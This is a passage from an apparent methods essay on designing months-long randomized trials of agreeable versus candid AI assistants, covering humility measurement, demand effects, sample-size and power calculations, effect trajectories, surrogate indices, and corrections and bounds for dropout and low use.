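Evidence is mixed on whether self-reports measure intellectual humility well. Hanel and colleagues' participants completed the comprehensive scale before the debate, and the correlations between its four subscales and humility in the debate ranged from −0.07 to 0.05. With about 300 people, the margin of error is roughly 0.11, so anything more than a weak relationship is unlikely in that setting. They also cite research in which people's ratings of their own humility barely agreed with other people's ratings of them, even among students who had worked on projects together.

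However, one short debate is a small sample of a person's behavior, and people may have been thinking of their family or friends when they filled in the scale. Hanel and colleagues suggest that questionnaires might better predict behavior averaged over many situations. Results from other tasks are more encouraging. In *Intellectual humility is associated with greater misinformation discernment and metacognitive insight*, Prike, Holloway and Ecker (2024) found that intellectually humbler people were better at telling true information from false and had more insight into their own accuracy. They were not simply more inclined to call everything false.

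A weak correlation between a questionnaire and a task does not show which one is at fault. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* points out that someone may stay polite in a disagreement out of humility or to avoid conflict, and may seek information out of curiosity or anxiety. A single task can therefore measure only how people behave in one artificial situation. Combining several measures reduces this problem, because anxiety may affect what people read but is less likely to affect their forecasts, written concessions and a relative's ratings of them in the same way.

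Researchers should keep the combined behavioral score separate from the questionnaire score, because averaging them would hide differences between the two. If participants in the candid arm score higher only on the questionnaire, they may have learned to describe themselves differently. If they score higher only on the behavioral tasks, they may have started judging themselves by a higher standard.

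### When participants guess the purpose

The same trial of reflective dialogue illustrates how a questionnaire can pick up a demand effect. An assistant openly taught the treatment group about being aware of the limits of their knowledge, being open to opposing views and being willing to revise their beliefs. The group explained these ideas in their own words, came up with examples, and then rated statements about the same ideas. Their humility scores rose by 0.19 points more on a seven-point scale than those of people who had discussed healthcare, pets or firefighters, and the difference was the same after 14 days.

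The conversation may have made people humbler, or it may have taught them which answers the researchers valued, and they could easily remember those for two weeks. The effect is also smaller than the paper's standardized figure of 0.46 suggests. That figure apparently comes from dividing by the standard deviation of the changes in people's scores. Dividing by the standard deviation of their starting scores, 0.76 points, gives about 0.25 SD, which is the fairer comparison with the 0.01 SD difference in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial.

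Over six months, participants in a trial of agreeable and candid assistants have many chances to notice that their assistant flatters or contradicts them, even though the trial gives no lessons in humility. Rathje and colleagues and Velez and colleagues both found that people tend to see bias in assistants that disagree with them, so participants may notice contradiction more than flattery. If people in the candid arm conclude that the study is about open-mindedness, they may try to appear open-minded, and candor will seem more effective than it is.

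Researchers cannot hide an assistant's personality from participants who use it every day, but they can make it harder for participants to guess what results the researchers expect. Recruitment text can truthfully describe a study of how people use AI assistants in daily life, without mentioning flattery, honesty or humility. Surveys can mix the humility statements with questions about work, sleep and news so that no topic stands out.

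After measuring every outcome, researchers should ask participants which kind of assistant they think they had and what they think the study was testing. Suppose that in the candid arm 60% correctly guess "candid", 15% guess "agreeable" and 25% don't know. Correct guesses exceed wrong ones by 45 percentage points. If the agreeable arm splits evenly between right and wrong guesses, its difference is zero, and only participants in the candid arm could tell, as a group, which assistant they had.

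Researchers should not drop everyone who guessed correctly. People may recognize a candid assistant because it persuaded them that they were wrong about something, so dropping them would leave the participants it affected least. Researchers can use the guesses to judge how serious a demand effect might be, but not to correct for it.

In 2018, the economists Jonathan de Quidt, Johannes Haushofer and Christopher Roth introduced a method for estimating how large a demand effect could be. They told some participants that the researchers expected higher answers and others that the researchers expected lower ones, then measured how far the answers moved. In a trial of assistants, a random fifth of each arm could receive one of these hints just before the final humility questionnaire. The following averages on a seven-point scale are invented.

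| Arm | Hint to answer lower | No hint | Hint to answer higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 4.95 | 5.00 | 5.06 |
| Candid | 5.14 | 5.20 | 5.27 |

Without hints, candor appears to raise humility by 0.20 points. The worst case for candor is that people in the candid arm had been inflating their answers while people in the agreeable arm had been lowering theirs. To allow for this, researchers compare the candid arm's low answers with the agreeable arm's high ones:

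5.14 − 5.06 = 0.08 points.

The opposite comparison, 5.27 − 4.95, gives an upper limit of 0.32. Even at the lower limit, candor would have a positive effect. This holds only if participants' own guesses influence them no more than the explicit hints do. That is plausible for a mild suspicion but less certain after six months of being contradicted. Across 11 standard economic tasks, de Quidt and colleagues found bounds averaging 0.13 SD, which is modest for many experiments but close to the 0.15 SD that researchers have used as the smallest meaningful effect of an assistant.

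Asking some questions in a separate survey makes it harder for participants to connect them with the assistant. Rathje and colleagues asked about gun control just before and just after a conversation about gun control, so the purpose was easy to guess. In a longer trial, a different research team could invite the same people to a general survey of opinions and social life, with its own name and no mention of AI. Participants would have to give consent at enrollment for researchers to link their answers across surveys. Because some would ignore the second invitation, the main survey should include a few of the same questions. Comparing the two sets of answers would also show whether people describe themselves as humbler when the assistant is on their minds.

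## How many people and how many months

The trials described so far found effects of about 0.03 to 0.25 SD. The number of people a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so detecting the smallest of these takes about 70 times as many people as detecting the largest.

### The basic calculation

With *n* people in each of two arms, the difference between the arms has a standard error of √(2/*n*) in SD units. Researchers usually call a difference significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which luck alone produces only 5% of the time. But estimates scatter around the true effect, so if the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all trials would miss it. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors from zero, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations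 below its middle. Researchers call this chance the trial's *power*. Setting the effect *d* equal to (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/*n*) and solving for *n* gives

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

people per arm. For an effect of 0.10 SD, that is about 1,570.

Asking people the same question before the trial reduces the number of people it needs. People already differ in how close they feel to their families, and researchers can remove much of this variation by adjusting each person's final answer for their first. If the two answers correlate at *ρ*, 1 − *ρ*² of the variance remains. With a correlation of 0.6, 0.64 of the variance remains, and about 1,005 people per arm are enough.

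The study needs 1,005 people per arm to answer the final survey. If a quarter of participants drop out, researchers need to start with 1,005 / 0.75 = 1,340 per arm.

| Effect (SD) | Earlier result of about this size | Completing, no baseline | Completing, with baseline | Starting, with 25% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | Eight weeks of hidden political arguments | 17,400 | 11,200 | 14,900 |
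| 0.06 | Leaving Facebook: emotional state | 4,360 | 2,790 | 3,720 |
| 0.10 | Two weeks without AI: loneliness | 1,570 | 1,005 | 1,340 |
| 0.20 | Three weeks with an agreeable rather than a neutral assistant: satisfaction with social interactions | 390 | 250 | 330 |
| 0.25 | A conversation designed to encourage humility | 250 | 160 | 210 |

Planning for an effect of 0.10 SD is safer than planning for 0.20 SD. The 0.20 SD result comes from the trial most like this one, but the outcome was exploratory, and luck may have inflated the result. If the true effect is 0.10 SD, a trial with 250 people completing in each arm has only a 29% chance of detecting it. Any estimate that did detect it would exaggerate it, because only estimates above 0.14 SD would be significant. An effect of 0.10 SD is also below the 0.15 SD that researchers have used as the smallest meaningful effect of an assistant.

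The experiment needs still more people if some never receive the treatment, for example because they never ask about anything on which the two assistants would differ. If the effect is 0.10 SD among people who receive the treatment but only 60% do, the average over everyone is 0.06 SD. The number of people needed per arm then rises from 1,340 to about 3,700 (1,340 divided by 0.6²). At the rates in the trial of hidden arguments, 26 weeks would cost $165 per person, or about $1.2 million for two arms of this size.

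A smaller trial can therefore be more powerful if it excludes people who are likely to drop out or not comply. The economist David McKenzie recommends removing them before the experiment begins, in the World Bank's *My practical tips for designing and analyzing powerful experiments*. Suppose that 60 of every 100 recruits would receive the treatment, and that a run-in period removes 28 of the other 40. Then 60 of the remaining 72 receive it, and the trial needs 1,340 / (60/72)² ≈ 1,930 people per arm instead of 3,700. Because some recruits leave during the run-in, researchers would have to recruit about 2,700 per arm.

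### Surveying people more than once

Surveying the same people repeatedly is often cheaper than finding new ones. McKenzie (2012), in *Beyond baseline and follow-up*, showed how much this helps. With one baseline survey, *r* follow-ups and a correlation of *ρ* between any two of a person's answers, the number needed per arm is

*n* = [2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²] × {[1 + (*r* − 1)*ρ*] / *r* − *ρ*²}.

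The fraction in the braces is the variance of a person's average answer over the follow-ups, and *ρ*² is the part that the baseline explains. With *ρ* = 0.6, the expression in braces equals 0.64 for one follow-up and 0.373 for three. Three follow-ups cut the number from 1,005 to about 590. Six would cut it to about 480, but adding more would never bring it below about 380.

More baseline surveys also help. With *m* baseline surveys, *mρ*² / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*] replaces *ρ*² in the formula. Four weekly surveys during a run-in and one final survey would reduce the required sample to about 760 people per arm. Velez and colleagues adjusted for six earlier measures of each person's view of basic income. Their standard error was 0.018 SD, compared with about 0.04 SD for unadjusted groups of the same size, so they had a good chance of detecting effects as small as 0.05 SD.

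Many researchers subtract each person's baseline answer from their last one and compare the changes. That leaves a variance of 2(1 − *ρ*), which is 0.8 when *ρ* is 0.6 and would require about 1,260 people per arm instead of 1,005. When *ρ* is below 0.5, subtracting is worse than ignoring the baseline. Adjusting for the baseline by regression (*ANCOVA*) avoids this problem.

Repeated surveys help most with outcomes that fluctuate. If the numbers of quarrels in different months have a correlation of only 0.3, three follow-ups halve the number of people needed. For a steadier outcome such as intellectual humility, with a correlation of 0.7, they cut it by about 40%. Extra surveys help only if they cover more time or reduce the errors people make when recalling a longer period. McKenzie points out in the World Bank's *Collecting more rounds of data to boost power* that three accurate monthly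 totals contain no more information about the average effect than one accurate total for the same three months.

The formula holds only if answers six months apart are as strongly correlated as answers two months apart, which is unlikely. Suppose researchers survey people at the start and after two, four and six months, and the correlation is 0.7 for answers two months apart, 0.6 for four months and 0.5 for six. The trial then needs about 660 people per arm, not 590. Using the average of the six correlations in the formula gives an even worse estimate, about 560. Burlig, Preonas and Woerman (2020) found in *Panel data and experimental design* that such shortcuts work with one baseline and one follow-up but give the wrong power in longer studies. For ANCOVA, they recommend simulating the planned trial many times, ideally with existing data on similar outcomes.

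The figure of 590 is for estimating the *average* effect over the three follow-ups, not the effect at the end. Suppose the effect is 0.02 SD after two months, 0.08 after four and 0.14 after six. With 590 people completing the trial in each arm, there is about a 61% chance of detecting the average effect of 0.08 SD, but an 85% chance of detecting the 0.14 SD effect using the last survey alone. If the effect instead shrinks from 0.14 to 0.02, the average could be significant even though almost no effect remains at six months. A trial meant to measure the effect of using an assistant for six months should make the six-month effect its main outcome and have enough people to estimate it on its own.

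### What extra arms and subgroups cost

For equally precise comparisons, each additional arm needs as many people as each of the first two. A trial of agreeable, candid and neutral assistants has three pairs to compare. Dividing the 5% threshold by three to correct for the multiple comparisons raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.39 and the number of people per arm from 1,340 to about 1,790. The total doubles, from 2,680 people in a two-arm trial to about 5,360.

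Even that may not be enough if the neutral assistant's effect lies halfway between the other two. It would then differ from each of them by only 0.05 SD, and detecting that difference takes four times as many people in each arm. McKenzie advises using few arms, intensive treatments, and arms that researchers can combine in the analysis, as they can in the two-by-two design for warmth and candor.

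Subgroup analyses need larger samples for a similar reason. If half the sample lives with family, the effect estimated among them alone has a standard error about 1.4 times that of the overall effect. For the difference in effect between people who live with family and those who don't, the standard error doubles, as it does for the interaction between warmth and candor. Detecting a difference of 0.10 SD therefore takes four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of 0.10 SD.

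In the trial by Velez and colleagues, the hidden arguments moved participants by 0.060 SD if they had trusted the platform and by 0.021 SD otherwise. This difference was well within the range of chance (p = 0.38). The p-value implies that the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference was at least about 0.12 SD, more than three times the trial's overall effect.

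### How an effect can develop

Very different histories can lead to the same result at six months. The table shows invented effects, in SD units, for people who use their assigned assistants for six months and then all return to an ordinary one.

| Course of the effect | Week 3 | Month 2 | Month 4 | Month 6 | Month 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate, then fading | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
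| Accumulating, gone after use ends | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Accumulating and persisting | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Delayed and persisting | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

A trial that stopped at week 3 would find the largest effect in the one case where the effect has almost disappeared at six months. A survey at month 2 helps distinguish an accumulating effect from a delayed one, and comparing months 4 and 6 shows whether the effect is still growing. Only the survey at month 9 shows whether it lasts. With about 1,005 people answering in each arm, the standard error at each date is about 0.036 SD, so researchers could easily tell fading from growth by month 6 but might not be able to tell a slow start from a delayed one.

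Trials of AI have already found several of these patterns. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, the appeal of friendly assistants faded, while differences between the conversation topics grew. In the first week, people who discussed emotional matters scored 7.2 points higher on a 100-point scale of reliance on the assistant than people who discussed policy. By the fourth week, the gap was 10.1 points. The gap in how comfortable they felt sharing personal information rose from 4.2 to 9.3 points. Velez and colleagues' weekly surveys showed no sign of growth, with estimates between −0.020 and 0.023 SD.

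Zhao and colleagues found a possible delayed effect. People who had given up AI for two weeks felt no more competent or autonomous than the control group in the endline survey, but two weeks later they scored 0.18 SD higher on both. Fewer people answered the later survey, so the difference could also reflect who answered.

Technology companies have followed some changes for much longer. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, most of them from online platforms, who agreed that short-run and long-run effects usually have the same sign. At Netflix, a decision based on two weeks of data would have matched one based on two months in 95% of 200 experiments. But the size of an effect can change a great deal. At Pinterest, a notification badge raised the number of daily users by 7% at first, but by only 2.5% later. At the music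 service Pandora, the effects of more advertising were in some cases more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

Reversals were more common when a company changed the quality of its content. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, people watched 0.5% less than the comparison group after three weeks, but more after three months. Facebook sent some users fewer, more relevant notifications, and their time on Facebook fell at first but had risen a year later. A candid assistant's effects could also be negative at first and positive later, but these experiments measured product use, and a relationship with a sister may not respond the same way.

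They do provide a rough guide to length. According to Sigerson and colleagues, changing a social media feed takes about a month to have half its final effect on daily use. If an assistant's effects grew at that pace, with half of the remaining growth happening each month, they would reach 38% of their final size after three weeks and 98% after six months. If they took six months to reach half their final size, a six-month trial would measure only that half.

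A longer trial can also need fewer people if the effect grows over time. An effect that grows from 0.05 SD at three weeks to 0.20 SD at six months takes one-sixteenth as many people to detect at the later date. An effect that fades takes more people to detect later, which is a reason not to recruit fewer people before anyone knows how the effect changes over time.

Researchers should also enroll people in waves over several months. If everyone starts in June, the six-month survey falls in December, and an effect that appears then might be due to family holidays instead of half a year of use. The arms would still be comparable, but the result might not hold at other times of year.

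### Why three weeks cannot forecast six months

The simplest forecast fits a straight line to the early weeks and extends it. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, the gap between the arms in daily social interactions widened by 0.014 SD a day over two weeks. If it had kept widening at that rate for 182 days, it would have grown by

182 × 0.014 ≈ 2.5 SD,

which would make the average person without AI more sociable than about 99% of the control group. Nobody would believe this forecast, but a smaller slope can produce a forecast that looks plausible and is just as wrong.

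Suppose each weekly conversation shifts a user's view of herself by 0.02 SD, and a fraction *r* of any shift remains at the next conversation, as in the earlier formula.

| Share surviving each week | Effect at week 3 | Effect at week 26 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.060 | 0.52 |
| 95% | 0.057 | 0.29 |
| 90% | 0.054 | 0.19 |

No feasible trial could distinguish the three effects at week 3, but by week 26 the largest is nearly three times the smallest.

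Even if the effect followed a straight line, three weeks would not be enough to measure its slope precisely. With surveys at weeks 1, 2 and 3, about 1,005 people per arm and a correlation of 0.6 between surveys, the slope has a margin of error of about 0.039 SD a week. If the line is extended another 24 weeks, that margin grows to about 0.9 SD in either direction.

### Ending the treatment at different times

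An effect measured at six months might come from what users learned in the first few weeks, or it might depend on continued use. Researchers can separate these by randomly choosing when each person stops using the assigned assistant (*staggered exit*). For example, a third of each arm could switch to the same ordinary assistant after two months, a third after four and a third after six, while everyone keeps answering the surveys.

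Let *D*(*a*, *t*) be the difference between the candid and agreeable arms at month *t* among people who used their assigned assistants for *a* months. Suppose *D*(2, 2) and *D*(6, 6) are both 0.08 SD. If *D*(2, 6) is 0.07 SD, most of the early effect lasted without further use, and four more months of use added almost nothing. If *D*(2, 6) is 0.01 SD, the effect persists only while people keep using the assistant. People who quit on their own probably differ from those who stay, so comparing those two groups would not distinguish between these cases.

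The method reduces precision. If 335 people per arm complete the trial in each exit group, the smallest effect that researchers can reliably detect within a single group is about 0.17 SD. With 1,340 people per arm, they might therefore assign only a minority to leave early, or treat the exit dates as exploratory.

The timing of announcements also matters, because participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial grew sadder mainly as the end approached. Researchers should tell participants at the start that their assistant may change, but give them the date only after they have completed the main survey.

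Everyone should also answer a survey some months after the assigned use ends, whatever the results at six months. Velez and colleagues planned a second endline four weeks after the first but canceled it because the first effect was so small. Canceling it saved money, but now nobody knows whether the effect lasted or a later one appeared. Zhao and colleagues would have missed the changes in competence and autonomy if they had made the same decision.

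### Predicting the long run from short-run measures

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a more sophisticated way for economists to forecast than extending a line. The method combines several short-run measures, called *surrogates*, into a prediction of the long-run outcome. It needs data from a short experiment that records each person's treatment and surrogates, and from a study that follows people for longer and records the surrogates and the long-run outcome, but not the treatment. Researchers use the longer study to learn how the surrogates predict the outcome, apply that prediction to everyone in the experiment, and compare the average prediction in the two arms.

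In the simplest case, this means multiplying the effect on each surrogate by its weight in the prediction. Suppose a long-running survey shows that closeness to family after six months rises by 0.4 SD for each SD of satisfaction with social interactions at week 3, and by 0.3 SD for each SD of time spent with others. These weights are invented. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the agreeable assistant changed satisfaction by −0.20 SD and time with others by −0.03 SD, compared with the neutral one. The predicted effect on closeness is

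0.4 × (−0.20) + 0.3 × (−0.03) ≈ −0.09 SD.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job training program in California. They set aside the long-run results from Riverside and used data from three other places to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare receipt predicted later employment. Six quarters of Riverside data were enough to come close to the program's actual nine-year effect, with standard errors 35% smaller.

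The method depends on three assumptions. The first is that nothing else explains the short-run difference between the arms, which random assignment satisfies. The second, *surrogacy*, is that among people with the same background and the same surrogates, knowing which treatment a person received does not improve the prediction of the outcome. The third is that the surrogates predict the outcome in the same way in both datasets.

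Surrogacy is hard to defend for an assistant that people keep using. Once the training program ended, it could affect later employment only through what it had already changed. But two women who are equally satisfied with their social lives at week 3 will hear different advice for another 23 weeks if one has an agreeable assistant and the other a candid one. Sigerson and colleagues note that, for this reason, any permanent change to a digital service violates the classical assumption.

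*Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) proposes a version for continuing treatments, which predicts each period from the one before. It requires each period's measures to capture everything through which earlier treatment affects later outcomes. For example, two users could report the same satisfaction and loneliness but respond differently to the next month of praise because only one has learned to discount flattery. Researchers would therefore also have to measure how much users discount flattery.

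The weights are also doubtful. Sociable people tend to be satisfied with their social lives at week 3 and close to their families at month 6, so the correlation between the two is probably larger than the effect of one on the other. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that hidden common causes like this can make surrogates overstate long-run effects, and that a treatment can improve the surrogates while worsening the outcome.

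In Athey and colleagues' example of how the third assumption can fail, clicks on an informative advertisement predict purchases but clicks on clickbait do not. Similarly, people who feel understood after talking about a quarrel may usually go on to repair the relationship, but perhaps not when the feeling comes from an assistant that praises everyone.

After someone has run a six-month trial, researchers could check whether the effects at week 3 or month 2 predicted the effects at month 6. If they did, researchers could use these early effects as surrogates and run shorter trials of later versions of the assistants. They should start with the short-run effect on the outcome itself, such as using the effect on closeness at month 2 to predict the effect on closeness at month 6, because the experts at the workshop found that more elaborate indices often do no better. But one trial would provide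 only one such comparison, and Athey and colleagues recommend building a library of surrogates that have worked across several studies.

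## Dropout, low use and use of other chatbots

Over six months, some participants will leave the trial, some will stop using their assistant, and some will take their problems to another chatbot. If one assistant drives more people away than the other, the arms will no longer be comparable, even if the researchers randomized them carefully.

Suppose 1,000 people receive each assistant, and neither assistant affects humility at all. In each arm, 300 people dislike being contradicted and average 4.0 on a seven-point humility scale. The other 700 average 5.0, so the whole arm averages 4.7. A tenth of both groups leaves the agreeable arm, and its average stays at 4.7. In the candid arm, half of the people who dislike contradiction leave, along with a tenth of the others. The 780 who remain average

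(150 × 4.0 + 630 × 5.0) / 780 ≈ 4.81.

Candor appears to have raised humility by 0.11 points, although no participant's humility changed. That is 0.14 SD, based on the standard deviation of 0.76 points in the trial of reflective dialogue, and is close to the smallest effect that researchers have considered meaningful.

Equal dropout rates do not rule out this bias. If people who value objectivity leave the agreeable arm as often as people who dislike contradiction leave the candid one, the remaining groups will be the same size but differ in temperament. Velez and colleagues therefore also tested whether 20 characteristics measured before treatment predicted response differently across arms, and found no sign that they did (p = 0.56).

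A chatbot trial can lose more people from one arm than the other, and those who leave can also differ from those who stay. In *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being*, 51 of 285 participants had left by the one-month follow-up, significantly more of them from the chatbot arm than from the control arm. Those who left had averaged 9.6 on a 27-point depression questionnaire at the start, compared with 7.0 for those who stayed.

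### How many people stay

The table compares completion in four trials. The last column shows how many participants would remain after 26 weeks if people kept leaving at the same weekly rate.

| Trial | Length | Who counts as completing | Completed | Remaining at 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues, AI arms | 3 weeks | People who finished all 12 conversations | 84.3% | 23% |
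| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | People who reached the final session, among those who had at least one conversation | 91.2% | 55% |
| Velez and colleagues | 8 weeks | People who answered the endline | 81% in every arm | 51% |
| Zhao and colleagues, two weeks without AI | 2 weeks | People who answered the endline | 85.9% | – |
| Zhao and colleagues, one day without AI | 2 weeks | People who answered the endline | 74.3% | – |

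These percentages measure different things. Ibrahim and colleagues count anyone who missed a conversation as lost, although some of those people may have answered the final survey. In their arm without AI, 90% completed the trial, but that required only two surveys. They report no significant difference in attrition across conditions (χ² = 2.05, p = 0.36), but the test apparently covered only the AI arms, since that p-value is correct for three groups and four would give about 0.56. Comparing 84.3% with 90% directly would give a p-value of about 0.004. This difference matters for comparisons with the arm without AI, but not for the comparison between the agreeable and neutral assistants.

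In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the rate falls slightly, to 89.7%, if the denominator is all 2,028 people who entered. The denominator matters much more in Velez and colleagues' trial, because a run-in removed unreliable participants before randomization. The 2,566 people who answered the endline were 81% of those randomized but only 58% of those who had enrolled.

In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, fewer people dropped out of the arm with the harder task, and the most likely reason is that it paid more. Participants could earn $102.25 in that arm and $27.96 in the other, including survey payments.

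The figures for 26 weeks come from raising each completion rate to the power of 26 divided by the trial's length. For Ibrahim and colleagues, that is

0.843^(26/3) ≈ 0.23.

This is only an illustration, because people do not leave at a constant rate. Those with little interest tend to leave early, and those who remain are more committed. *Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions* (Jabir, Lin and colleagues, 2024) combined 41 randomized trials of mental health chatbots. On average, the chatbot arms lost 18% of participants in trials of up to eight weeks and 27% in longer ones. At a constant rate, an arm that lost 18% in eight weeks would lose 48% in 26 weeks. The short and long trials had different participants and programs, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the table's last column is too pessimistic.

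Studies can still lose most of their sample when the gap between surveys is much longer. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports a survey of 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters. Of these, 439 (37%) answered again about a year later.

The earlier sample size calculations assumed 25% dropout. If half the participants drop out, researchers need to start with 2,010 people per arm instead of 1,340. Recruiting more people restores the trial's precision but doesn't reduce bias from dropout.

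### Correcting for people who leave

Most corrections assume that answers are *missing at random*, meaning that people who skip the final survey would have given, on average, the same answers as people with the same recorded history who completed it. Dropout can then depend on anything the researchers have recorded, such as age, earlier closeness to family or a low rating of the assistant in month 3.

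Ibrahim et al. and Zhao et al. both used *full-information maximum likelihood*, which relies on this assumption. The method fits a statistical model to every answer, including those from people who later dropped out. If a woman reports feeling less close to her sister in months 2 and 4 and then drops out, her early answers still contribute to the estimate. In effect, the model treats her like people who gave similar early answers and stayed.

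*Inverse-probability weighting* gives more weight to respondents who resemble the people who left. In the invented trial, half of the people who dislike contradiction stayed in the candid arm, so each of them counts as 1 / 0.5 = 2 people. Nine-tenths of the others stayed, so each counts as 1 / 0.9 ≈ 1.11. The weighted average is

(150 × 2 × 4.0 + 630 × 1.11 × 5.0) / 1,000 ≈ 4.7,

and the false effect disappears. The price is a small loss of precision, because the 780 weighted answers are worth about 726 unweighted ones.

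The correction works here only because the researchers asked at the start how people react to contradiction, and because the 150 who left were like the 150 who stayed. If those who left would instead have averaged 3.8 and those who stayed 4.2, the weighted average would be 4.76, and more than half of the bias in the original example would remain.

Jabir and colleagues found no characteristic of participants that reliably predicted dropout across trials, so recording age and starting mood may not be enough. It should help more to ask participants about their experience with the assistant, such as how much they enjoyed it last week and whether it said anything that upset them.

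Velez and colleagues committed in advance to reporting weighted estimates only if tests showed that response rates or the kinds of people responding differed between arms. Neither test found a difference. This rule prevents researchers from choosing the estimate they prefer, but a test can miss a modest imbalance. Reporting both weighted and unweighted estimates, whatever the tests show, would be safer.

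### Bounding the damage

If people leave for reasons that nobody recorded, researchers can still calculate how large the bias could be. The usual method comes from *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (Lee, 2008), a study of a US job training program. Only employed people have wages, and the training may have affected who got a job, so comparing the wages of employed people in the two arms could be misleading. Survey answers pose the same problem because they exist only for people who respond.

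Lee bounds estimate the effect on *always-responders*, people who would answer the final survey in either arm. The method assumes *monotonicity*, meaning that the assignment can change people's willingness to answer in only one direction. For the trial by Zhao and colleagues, this would mean that the two-week arm, with its larger bonus, led some people to answer who otherwise would not have, and discouraged nobody from answering.

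Under that assumption, everyone who answered in the one-day arm is an always-responder, so always-responders make up 74.3% of participants. In the two-week arm, 85.9% answered. The share of these respondents who answered only because of their assignment is

(85.9 − 74.3) / 85.9 ≈ 13.6%,

or about 36 of the 263. Nobody knows which 36. The extreme possibilities are that they were the loneliest people in the arm or the least lonely, so the method removes 13.6% from one end of the distribution and then from the other. If loneliness follows a bell curve, removing the top 13.6% lowers the average by

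0.218 / 0.864 ≈ 0.25 SD,

where 0.218 is the height of the curve at the cutoff and 0.864 is the share that remains. Removing the bottom 13.6% raises it by the same amount. The estimated effect on loneliness was −0.10 SD, so the bounds are roughly

−0.10 − 0.25 = −0.35 SD and −0.10 + 0.25 = 0.15 SD.

Dropout alone could therefore hide a much larger benefit or turn a small harm into an apparent benefit, even before allowing for chance.

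Baseline measures narrow this range. Researchers can trim the part of each person's final answer that her first answer does not predict. If the two answers correlate at 0.8, which is plausible for loneliness over a few weeks, that part has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. The shift shrinks from 0.25 to 0.15 SD, and the bounds become −0.25 and 0.05. Researchers can also trim separately within groups of similar people and average the results. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) explains that this never widens the bounds, and *Generalizing Trimming Bounds for Endogenously Missing Outcome Data Using Random Forests* (2023) uses machine learning to account for many characteristics.

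The bounds describe unlikely worst cases. Zhao and colleagues found that weighting for dropout gave estimates similar to their main ones, which is reassuring if they recorded the characteristics that mattered.

The direction of a large effect can remain clear after heavy trimming. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a field experiment on ways of working with AI in which many more outcomes were missing from the treatment group than from the control group. On one task, trimming 24% of the control group's outcomes gave bounds of −7.0 and −3.3 points around an estimate of −5.0, so the effect was clearly negative. On another, trimming 29% gave bounds of −1.6 and 1.9 around an estimate of 0.8, so the direction was uncertain. An assistant's personality is expected to have small effects, so their direction is more likely to be uncertain too.

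Lee bounds have a further weakness in a trial of agreeable and candid assistants. Some people may quit only if they are contradicted and others only if they are flattered, which violates monotonicity. If both arms lost the same share of people, the method would trim nobody and produce bounds with no width, even though the remaining groups might be quite different. The safest alternative is to make no assumption about the missing people. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a participant apologized after her last quarrel, researchers would calculate the effect as if everyone missing from one arm had apologized and nobody missing from the other had, and then do the reverse. If a fifth of each arm is missing, these bounds are 40 percentage points apart, which is too wide to be useful.

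### Keeping people in the study

Because the corrections are so limited, preventing dropout is worth a good deal of money. Pay should be the same in both arms and should depend on completing surveys rather than using the assistant. Several of the trials paid a bonus for frequent conversations. Under such a bonus, people who avoid a candid assistant because they dislike criticism would earn less, and the lower pay might lead them to skip the surveys too.

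A run-in removes people who would have left anyway. Velez and colleagues required participants to have completed at least one of the two most recent tasks or surveys and to be reachable by email or text message. Researchers could also let everyone try a frank assistant for a day during the run-in, so that people who cannot tolerate one leave before randomization. The results would then apply only to people who can tolerate a frank assistant, and researchers could no longer tell from the trial how many of a product's users would quit.

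Jabir and colleagues found lower dropout in trials that combined the chatbot with human support, gave it a visual appearance or let people track their symptoms. Other differences between these trials and the rest may explain the lower dropout. Regular contact with a member of the research team is still a sensible precaution, provided that both arms receive the same amount and the staff do not know which assistant each participant has.

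The most important rule is to keep surveying people who stop using their assistant. They can still answer surveys, so researchers lose their outcomes only if they treat them as having left the study. In the survey of Character.AI users, 108 of the 439 people who returned after a year no longer used chatbots. *Living with AI Companions* kept them in the analysis and recorded their use as zero. The woman who quarrels with her sister may stop using a candid assistant in month 2, but she can still report in month 6 how she and her sister are getting along.

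Researchers can follow up intensively with a random sample of the people who ignore every invitation, instead of sending all of them more reminders. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 people in an arm don't answer. The researchers telephone a random 50 of them, offer a larger payment and ask only the five most important questions. If 40 respond, their answers represent four-fifths of the missing people, and the unknown share of the arm falls from 20% to 4%. If the follow-up works equally well in both arms, the worst-case bounds for apologies would be 8 percentage points apart instead of 40.

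### When people hardly use the assistant

Low use biases a trial less than dropout does, because researchers can still compare all participants by the arm they were assigned to. But it makes the difference between arms smaller. In an extreme case, *Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents’ Body Image and Mental Health* reports that only 327 of the 858 young people assigned to a chatbot (38%) ever opened it.

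The complier average causal effect, which the Facebook trial also reported, corrects for this. In the trial by Velez and colleagues, assignment to the persuasive assistant raised the share of people who heard it argue its side by 51 percentage points. Assignment made no difference to whether the other 49% heard the arguments. If it also had no effect on their views, then

intention-to-treat effect = 0.51 × effect on compliers + 0.49 × 0,

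and the effect on compliers is

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD.

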